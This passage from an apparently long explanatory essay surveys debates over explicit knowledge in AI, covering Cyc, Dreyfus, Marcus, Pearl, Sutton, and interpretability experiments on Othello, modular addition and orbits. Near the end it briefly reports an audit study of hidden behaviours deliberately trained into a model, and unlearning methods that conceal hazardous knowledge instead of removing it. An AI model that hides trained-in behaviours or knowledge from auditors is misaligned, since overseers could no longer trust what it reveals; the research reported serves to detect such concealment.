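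The airport example also shows a weakness of plain deduction. If we add the premise that the car has a flat tyre, the old premises still imply that I can drive to the airport, because in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Whoever writes the rules would have to list every exception in advance or use a logic in which rules hold only by default.

### Forty years of common sense

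Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the largest attempt to write knowledge into a system, in 1984. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, wanted to cure the brittleness of expert systems such as MYCIN. They reported that machine learning had not solved the problem either and, in their view, had trouble scaling up because it lacked a base of real-world knowledge. Lenat added in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that a system facing an unexpected situation needs to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in some distant subject. An expert system that knows only about infections has no such knowledge to draw on.

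Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how this style of reasoning works. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The answer follows from six rules: 

- a daughter is one's child;
- people love their children;
- a first step is a significant accomplishment;
- someone who sees an event knows who did what;
- people are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant;
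- people smile when something makes them happy.

The inference engine assumes that the person is not smiling, combines this with the rules two statements at a time, and reaches a contradiction. It records each step, so anyone can ask why and get the full argument.

The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true. If each of the six rules held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 74% of the time. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and a hundred independent rules that each hold 99% of the time would all hold only 37% of the time. The conclusion may still be true for other reasons, but as Lenat and Marcus themselves point out, being able to read an argument does not guarantee that it is reliable.

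Cyc's staff looked for common sense in what writers leave out. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff wrote down such facts in the most general form that was still usually true, which saved a great deal of work. Ten thousand kinds of living thing make about 50 million pairs, but one rule covered them all, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. From this rule Cyc could infer, for example, that a moose is not a mouse.

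Even so, the knowledge base took about 2,000 person-years to build and contains tens of millions of hand-written statements. Cyc's general theorem prover, which could in principle reason about anything, was so slow that it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Around 2013 the team quietly switched it off and noticed no difference except that Cyc sometimes ran faster. More than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners had taken over its work, including one that balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked experts how they avoided such laborious reasoning, and often built another reasoner from the answer. Cyc, the most determined attempt to state knowledge explicitly, thus came to depend on a large number of procedures.

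*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. That makes it hard to judge how well Cyc worked. But Cyc did not become the foundation for machine learning that Lenat had hoped for, and the systems that now answer everyday questions were developed without it.

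### Skill without rules

Two philosophers had already given reasons to doubt that explicit knowledge is enough for intelligence. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult rules well or badly, for instance by picking one that doesn't fit the case. If doing this well required consulting a second rule, consulting that one well would require a third, and so on, and nobody would ever act. At some point a person must know how to act without consulting a rule.

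Ryle's argument shows that a system can't consist of statements alone. It doesn't rule out the advice taker, because the computer deduces by running an inference engine, without consulting a rule about how to deduce. But experience with Cyc suggests that the part of the system that isn't statements may have to be large.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called such competence tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and for a given tilt the curve must be sharper at lower speeds, in inverse proportion to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride. An engineer could put the rule into a machine, but Polanyi's point is that the cyclist can't supply it. For many skills,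 such as recognising a face, nobody else has been able to supply a rule either.

### Dreyfus and the first charge of alchemy

In the 1960s Hubert Dreyfus used this line of thought to criticize AI. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation hired Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to assess research led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared such forecasts with the results. A ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mainly learned how hard it was.

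Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. A digital computer needs information in explicit, unambiguous pieces, but people use information they never make explicit. He quoted a chess player who began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then worked through possible moves. The player noticed this without checking every piece in turn. Borrowing from Polanyi, Dreyfus proposed that the rest of the board stays at the fringe of consciousness and draws the player's attention to the places that matter. People can also tell what is essential in a problem and leave a word's meaning vague until the situation requires more precision.

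He then argued that a programmer who tries to spell all this out will get stuck in one of three ways:

- *The list of facts never ends.* A bet on a horse race normally depends on the horse's age, jockey and record. But it might also depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program can't check everything that might matter, and if it leaves things out it will sometimes miss what a person would notice.
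- *Planning leads to a regress.* To solve a messy problem, a program must first pick out what is relevant. If another program does the picking, it faces the same problem.
- *Context leads to a circle.* The meaning of each word depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on it in turn.

From this Dreyfus derived a forecast for each kind of intelligent activity.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Prospects on digital computers, according to Dreyfus |
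|---|---|---|
| Association | word-by-word translation with a dictionary | good |
| Simple formal | nim, proofs in simple logic | good |
| Complex formal | chess, Go | limited |
| Non-formal | riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | none |

Dreyfus compares AI to alchemy at the end of his paper. Alchemists could distil quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success kept them trying to make gold for centuries. He noted that people did eventually turn lead into gold, but only by working on the nucleus of the atom. He also described a man who climbs a tree and can report steady progress towards the moon. Early success at simple tasks therefore doesn't show that a method will reach its goal.

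Dreyfus's complaint was almost the reverse of Rahimi's. He criticised programs because they had stopped improving, though their makers could explain them line by line.

Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on the accusations against Simon. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess, but an MIT program beat him in 1967.

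His record since then is mixed. The programs he criticised did not go on to translate languages or recognise faces, and his doubts about long lists of facts anticipated Cyc's troubles. But digital computers now do much of what he put in the last row of the table. One of his examples came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who claimed that no imaginable program could tell that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", which today's language models routinely do.

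Dreyfus argued that nobody can write down the rules for human skills, and wrongly concluded that no digital computer could have those skills. He saw the gap in this argument, granting that a computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations for its physics, but he dismissed this as hopeless in practice. A neural network falls between written rules and a physical simulation of the brain. Every multiplication in it is explicit, as a digital computer requires, but nobody has written down the skill. Dreyfus even remarked that a translation program would have to "learn about the world", but rejected this solution because he thought learning a language already required the human abilities that computers lacked. Deep learning is therefore evidence for his view that human skill can't be written down as rules, but against his view that digital computers can't acquire it.

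### What Marcus thought networks lacked

Deep learning had a similar critic in the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten limits of the method "thus far". Much of the list fits into one argument:

1. A trained network does well on cases close to its training examples, but often fails further away.
2. The world keeps producing cases that are further away.
3. People handle them with abstract rules, prior knowledge and an understanding of causes.
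4. Networks have no natural way to represent these.

Marcus concluded that engineers should combine networks with explicit symbols.

The first premise rests partly on an experiment from 1997. Marcus trained small networks to repeat numbers written in binary, using only even numbers. They learned the training examples and often got new even numbers right, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14.

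This happened because even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input was always 0 during training. In gradient descent, the slope of the loss for any weight attached to an input is proportional to that input, so the weights attached to the last input never changed. The network also learned to output 0 as the last digit every time, so it turned 15, which is 1111, into 1110. The training data fit two rules equally well, "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0", and gradient descent found the second.

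A person would choose the first, but a network can do so without symbols. If an engineer uses one small network for all the digits, with the same weights in every position, it learns from the other positions to turn 1 into 1, and then gets 15 right. Marcus acknowledged that convolution, which shares weights across an image in this way, solves some problems of this kind, but objected that the solution isn't general. The experiment shows that a network needs a suitable inductive bias, but it is weaker evidence that the bias must take the form of written rules.

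To illustrate abstraction, Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21. A person who hears the definition can immediately say whether a friend has one. In 2018 deep learning had no mechanism for learning from such a definition. Two years later, OpenAI's researchers showed the language model GPT-3 one worked example and then gave it definitions of other invented words, and it used them sensibly in sentences. Marcus had also written that nobody had tried to use deep learning for questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. People now often ask chatbots such questions. So part of the fourth premise was true of the networks of 2018, but not of deep learning in general.

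Marcus's point about prior knowledge has held up better. He thought the field was biased against using what people already know. For example, researchers had trained a network to predict from images whether towers of blocks would fall, without giving it the laws of motion, which physicists have known for centuries. He also noted that it isn't obvious how to insert a statement such as "all men are mortal" into a set of weights. McCarthy had raised much the same problem sixty years earlier.

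### Fitting and modelling

In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche distinguished two ways to build a program that finds a dog wearing a hat in a photograph. The model-based way represents knowledge about dogs and hats and reasons with it. The function-based way fits a function from pixels to labels, as students fit a curve to measurements in a physics lab.

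Darwiche did not claim that fitting functions to data must fail. Any behaviour, intelligent or not, amounts to some function from inputs to outputs. Success depends on whether the function is compact enough to store and evaluate, and whether engineers can estimate it from the data they have. In his view, the surprise of the 2010s was that tasks such as speech recognition met both conditions, and researchers learned more from this about the tasks than about neural networks.

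He added that people had lowered the standard of success. Early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of perfection, because a mistake might cause a diplomatic crisis. Today, a person who can't read French is happy with any translation of a web page that gives the gist.

Both points imply that the limits of fitting functions to data have to be found by experiment, and systems have since passed some of the limits Darwiche expected. He asked whether deep learning could match a competent middle-school pupil on a science test. In 2019 a program from the Allen Institute for AI, built largely on language models, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in an eighth-grade exam.

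### Seeing, doing and imagining

The critique has mathematical support on the question of causes. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three ascending levels. Association concerns what we can infer from an observation, such as a disease from a symptom. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, for instance by banning cigarettes. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently. We can't answer questions at one level using only information from a lower one.

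An invented survey shows why. It covers 1,000 people, half of whom take a food supplement.

| Group | People | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, take the supplement | 400 | 90% |
| Exercise, don't take it | 100 | 60% |
| Don't exercise, take it | 100 | 40% |
| Don't exercise, don't take it | 400 | 10% |

Altogether, 80% of people who take the supplement are healthy, compared with 20% of those who don't. How many people would be healthy if everyone took it?

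Suppose first that people's exercise habits come before the supplement, and that sporty people are keener on supplements. Giving it to everyone would then leave the habits as they are. Half the population exercises and would be 90% healthy, and the other half would be 40% healthy, so the answer is 65%. Pearl writes this calculation as

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z),

where X is taking the supplement, Y is being healthy, and the sum runs over the values z of the third factor, here exercising or not. The term do(X) means that someone makes X happen and doesn't merely observe it.

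Suppose instead that the supplement gives people the energy to exercise. If everyone took it, 80% would exercise, as 80% of those who take it do now. The answer is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%.

Both causal models reproduce the table exactly, but one predicts 65% and the other 80%. A survey of a million people with the same proportions would not help choose between them. Choosing requires either knowing which came first or running an experiment.

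Even a perfect experiment leaves questions at the third level unanswered. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to take another supplement or go without it, and half of each group is healthy. The supplement may do nothing, or half the population may be healthy only with it and the other half only without it. If Ann took it and is healthy, she would have been healthy without it only in the first case. Researchers can't check this because they can't observe her over the same year without the supplement.

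These limits depend on the kind of data, not on the learner's ability, so they apply to a human statistician as much as to a neural network. A learner with other kinds of data may avoid them. Pearl himself says that a child learns the effects of actions by playing with things.

Pearl also argues that a system can't cope with changed conditions without a causal model, because associations don't reveal which mechanisms have changed. This is partly right. If everyone in the survey stopped exercising, a system trained only on supplements and health would still predict that 80% of those who take the supplement are healthy, when the true figure would be 40% under either model. But a network trained on all three columns would correctly predict 40% with no causal diagram, though without the diagram nobody could have been sure beforehand that this prediction would be right.

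A causal diagram also depends on the knowledge of whoever draws it. In the supplement case, the data can't test the diagram's assumptions, as Pearl acknowledges for graphs of this form, so the answer is only as good as that knowledge. Aronow and Sävje (2020), in *Review of The Book of Why*, call Pearl a giant of the field but find some of the book's conclusions "unrealistically optimistic".

### The bitter lesson

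*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known reply to people who want to build knowledge into AI systems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, argued that 70 years of AI research show general methods that use computation to be the most effective "by a large margin". He argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, simpler methods that use more of it soon overtake designs that rely on human knowledge. Researchers build in that knowledge because they plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which would make it one of the few ways to improve performance.

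Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Sutton recalls that this dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. He concludes that engineers should build in only methods for finding and capturing the world's complexity. He wants AI agents that "can discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered.

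This is strong historical evidence because the same thing happened in several fields, but the cases don't fit the slogan exactly. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess, judged positions using thousands of features that its engineers had chosen, some with the help of grandmasters. Darwiche points out that AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined neural networks with search and other techniques that were decades old. Vision networks succeeded with convolution, which builds in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left.

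Sutton's lesson also concerns which method scores best as computation grows, so it offers less guidance where data are scarce and more computation can't make up for that, or where someone needs to read and check what a system relies on. Sutton argues against people putting knowledge into an intelligent system, but he doesn't deny that the system needs it.

### Knowledge from text, action and instructions

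A system can get knowledge without an engineer writing it in, for example from text. Cyc's staff noted that writers leave common sense unstated, so a language model's training text will seldom include the fact that barns have no heads. But the model is trained to predict the next word, and after "The horse was led into the barn while its" the best predictions depend on what horses and barns have. Text also includes the results of experiments. Medical journals report what happened when doctors gave a drug to patients chosen at random, so Pearl's limit on passive observation doesn't apply in any simple way to a model trained on them.

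A system can also acquire knowledge by acting. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess and Atari games without a program to compute the results of its moves. It learned to predict the consequences that mattered and searched through those predictions. DeepMind built in the search method but not the knowledge of the games.

In both cases the knowledge ends up in the weights, so critics are still right that the system contains no explicit knowledge, but this doesn't mean it contains no knowledge at all. Experiments on the networks themselves are needed to determine whether the weights hold anything that should count as knowledge.

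People can also give a network explicit statements when they use it. An employee can paste a company's refund rules into a chatbot and ask whether a customer qualifies. If the employee changes a rule, the answer usually changes. This is close to McCarthy's advice taker, whose behaviour anyone could improve "merely by making statements to it". It also avoids the difficulty of inserting a sentence into a set of weights, because the sentence is part of the input.

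The advice taker's inference guarantees true conclusions from true premises, whereas a language model's weights don't guarantee that it will apply a rule, or apply it correctly. Lenat and Marcus therefore propose that the two kinds of system check each other. A language model's claim is suspect if no logical argument supports it, and a logic program's deduction is equally suspect if hardly any human text has ever mentioned it.

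### Three critics of language models

By 2025 Marcus, Sutton and LeCun were all criticising language models, for different reasons. Marcus still wanted to combine neural networks with explicit models of the world that a program can consult and update. He complained, among other things, that language models could recite the rules of chess yet make illegal moves.

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end, although many people cite them as the latest proof of the bitter lesson. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal in the world that would make one outcome better than another. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them.

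LeCun argues that text provides too little information, and that a system must learn how the physical world behaves from richer data such as video. He thinks it should predict an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. The system should then use those predictions to plan. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems.

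Sutton, LeCun and Marcus all think an intelligent system needs a model of the world. Sutton and LeCun expect the system to learn that model, and neither requires that people be able to read it. Marcus wants at least part of the model in symbols that people can inspect and correct.

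## What trained networks learn about the world

Sutton and LeCun expect AI systems to learn their own world models. A world model, as the term is used here, is an internal representation of how a domain works that can answer questions beyond those used in training. Such a model would be spread across weights that nobody can read, so it isn't obvious how to detect it. Accurate predictions don't prove that a network has one, because a curve fitted to drop times can also predict accurately, even though it can't be adapted to the Moon as the law of free fall can.

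Whether a system with a world model understands anything depends partly on how understanding is defined. According to Nguyen, some people count competent behaviour as understanding, others look at how a system's inner states are organised and what effects they have, and others require a connection with perception or action. Researchers can at least test inner states by experiment, though a network can pass one test and fail another. They can look for information inside a network, alter that information to see whether the outputs change accordingly, or retrain the network on a new task that depends on the same knowledge.

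### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have flipped several times.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The data were lists of moves, such as A4 or H6, without the rules or the layout of the board. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so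 the network can't simply have memorised games.

The researchers trained probes to look for the board. A probe is a small separate network that takes the activations (the numbers that neurons produce) and predicts whether a given square is black, white or empty. The best probes got 1.7% of the squares wrong. On an untrained network they got 26% wrong, which is much better than the 47% error from always answering "empty". So even a network that can't play contains some information about the board, because its activations depend on the moves. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe finds.

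Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations partway through a game until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the computation continue. Editing one layer had little lasting effect, because the next layer restored the original disc from activations that the edit hadn't changed, so they edited each later layer as well. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

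Nobody programmed a representation of the board into the network, but something in it represents the board and controls the moves, even in positions that can't occur in the training data. This is strong evidence against the claim that a trained network contains no knowledge of its subject.

Researchers took longer to work out how the network represented that knowledge. Li and colleagues found that linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got the error below 10% by probing for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong description.

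Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that probes can also succeed through accidental correlations, so they trained seven language models on Othello and tested whether a simple mapping could align one model's representations with another's, instead of probing them. The representations matched closely, which suggests the models had found much the same structure. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. But when they had to produce two moves at once, the error rate rose to 2.8–6.2%, so what they had learned was less useful for looking ahead.

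Later analysis also found that the original network works out the state of the board with many local rules. One of them applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The network has learned to track the board without learning the general rule that a person would use for every line.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have also found a network that learned a general method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and 113 is subtracted from any sum above 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers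 call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The network does the sum by turning numbers into angles, as on a clock with 113 hours:

1. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the two inputs with the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, at the correct answer.
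4. It adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

The last step is necessary because the scores for a single k are too close together. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five values of k count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is 8 too high totals about 1.4.

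Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's calculation. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the others. Replacing the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines also lowered the loss. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later set out formal conditions that such an explanation should meet and found that this one meets them.

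The explanation also shows why generalisation came so late. The network developed the circular method gradually, well before its accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the method. Grokking did not occur without such a penalty.

Here a network learned a correct procedure from examples, and people then made that knowledge explicit as a formula anyone can read and check. But a different network may solve the same problem differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work showing that networks can learn an alternative method, nicknamed "pizza", or several methods side by side.

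It is also unclear how far the result extends to ordinary addition in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) cites evidence that wave-like components are critical when a version of GPT-2 adds numbers, and preliminary signs of the same in larger models. Other researchers have found collections of rough rules. In Claude, for example, one rule estimates 36 + 59 as near 92, while another part of the calculation makes the answer more precise. These findings may not conflict, because a model could use waves and rough rules together.

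### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws explained Kepler's ellipses and could also be applied to new problems, such as calculating the force between two bodies. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits learns Newton's laws.

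Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of each body. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. If the network had learned to represent these quantities, a little further training should let it predict anything that depends on them in a simple way. Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly.

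They then retrained it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. In five samples, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force depend only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For comparison, they ran the same search on the answers of a very simple method, which received the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the two most similar examples. That search recovered Newton's law all five times.

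One reasonable objection to part of this is that the force on a planet depends on its mass, which nobody could work out from its path in the main simulation because the mass has almost no effect on the path. But in the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1. That removes the masses and leaves only direction and distance, and the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal the ratio of their masses, and it didn't recover the law either.

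A harder objection to answer is that the comparison method started with the right variables, and finding those is most of the work. The network could also have learned something true about orbits other than Newton's account, as Kepler did when he described orbits correctly without the law of force behind them. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only check for a world model that someone has specified in advance. So the experiment is good evidence that the network didn't learn anything that transfers from orbits to forces, but it doesn't show that the network learned nothing about orbits.

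The researchers ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board position in a small set a random label, 0 or 1, retrained the network on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than one that had never been trained on Othello. Four other designs improved with Othello training, but none scored above 0.70. The networks also tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, which their original training had not required them to tell apart.

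The Othello training still helped the transformer learn to say which colour had more discs on the board, raising its accuracy from 75% to 96%. Li and colleagues showed that a network uses the board to choose legal moves. The later results suggest that it doesn't always rely on the board when learning something else, so a network can have real knowledge that only partly transfers to new tasks.

Building in more knowledge can help. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design and could then recover the law of gravitation from it. Vafa's group also gave three language models from 2025 the force at 10 of 450 points on an orbit, without saying that the numbers were forces, and the models' guesses for the rest were mostly poor. Newton's law was surely in their training text, so their difficulty may have been recognising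 that it applied. The test was small, though, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### One picture, two networks

A network's outputs may reveal little about how it is organised inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

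The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the program produced variations on them, sometimes adding neurons to the networks that generated the pictures. Nobody had set out to make a skull. The researchers then took a network of the same design with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the picture, which produced a skull that looks identical to the first.

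Each neuron has a value at every point, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while every such change in the trained network distorted the picture without any clear meaning.

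Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured, because the network computes the same thing in several unconnected places, and entangled, because features that ought to be independent affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have learned a single method of adding, or it may just have separate methods that cover more cases, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

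The skull is weak evidence about large models, however. Visitors to Picbreeder liked symmetrical pictures, so they selected networks with symmetry built in early. The trained network had only one picture to copy, and every point in it was available for training, so learning symmetry as a general principle would not have helped. A network trained on thousands of skulls might well learn it, a possibility Kumar and colleagues leave open. It is also unclear whether gradient descent caused the disorder, since networks evolved towards a fixed target picture in earlier experiments also became bloated. Kumar and colleagues did test whether looking at one neuron at a time was hiding order in the trained network, but it still looked disordered when they tried other ways of combining the neurons.

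The comparison does show that a network can produce perfect outputs without an orderly representation. This matters to someone who wants to adapt the network to draw another face, though not to someone who only wants this skull. The finding therefore bears on whether the network's knowledge transfers, not on whether it has any.

### How much people can read

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's weights and activations produce its outputs. The explanation of how a trained network does modular addition is one of the field's best results, but researchers disagree about how close they are to explaining networks in general.

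The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases whose networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family of networks has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. To meet ARC's strict standard for explaining a network, researchers must estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, as precisely as they could by using the same amount of computation to run it on random lists.

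| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

In the largest of these, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest when one particular number is left out. Its researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that gets 99% right, more than the trained network does, but with 22 neurons instead of 16. They have not yet explained most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network.

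This standard is arguably too high for practical purposes, since an engineer can often repair a machine without being able to calculate its failure rate from the blueprints. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata gave a much more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, based on asking what individual neurons do.

Many researchers had given up on single neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated things. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers therefore trained second networks to separate the concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools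 for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. In language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, provide further evidence against "no knowledge", this time from language models. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of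 the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Knowing what each neuron does is not enough to know how neurons work together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the selected parts of one model, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that few neurons matter for any one token. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model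 needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so there is more to explain in larger models even if each neuron can be interpreted.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study also found that most of the methods it tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model's failure to answer a question is poor evidence that it lacks the answer.

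testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a problem that applies to all this work on language models. Researchers describe neurons by studying them on a chosen set of prompts, but a main reason for looking inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in situations nobody has tried. A description that fits ordinary text may fail on unusual text, just as a test score may. Nanda and colleagues could check their account of modular addition on all 12,769 possible inputs, which is out of the question for a language model.

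## Data unlike the training data: guarantees and image tests

An ordinary test score is a sound estimate of a model's performance only on data from the same source as the training data. Performance on other data depends on how they differ from the training data.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as an email, and y its correct label, spam or not spam. A source of data has a distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of the two. We can split it up in two ways:

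P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often each email turns up, and P(y | x) is the probability that a given email is spam. P(y) is the overall share of spam, and P(x | y) describes what spam and ordinary mail look like. Researchers name a distribution shift after the part that changes:

- *Covariate shift.* P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, describe a user who trains a spam filter on a work mailbox and then installs it at home. The filter may take many private emails for spam, though the user's idea of spam is the same as before.
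- *Label shift.* P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Spammers get hold of an address, and the share of spam rises from 2% to 50%, but spam looks just as it did.
- *Concept shift.* P(y | x) changes. One user welcomes a shop's newsletter and another counts the same newsletter as spam.

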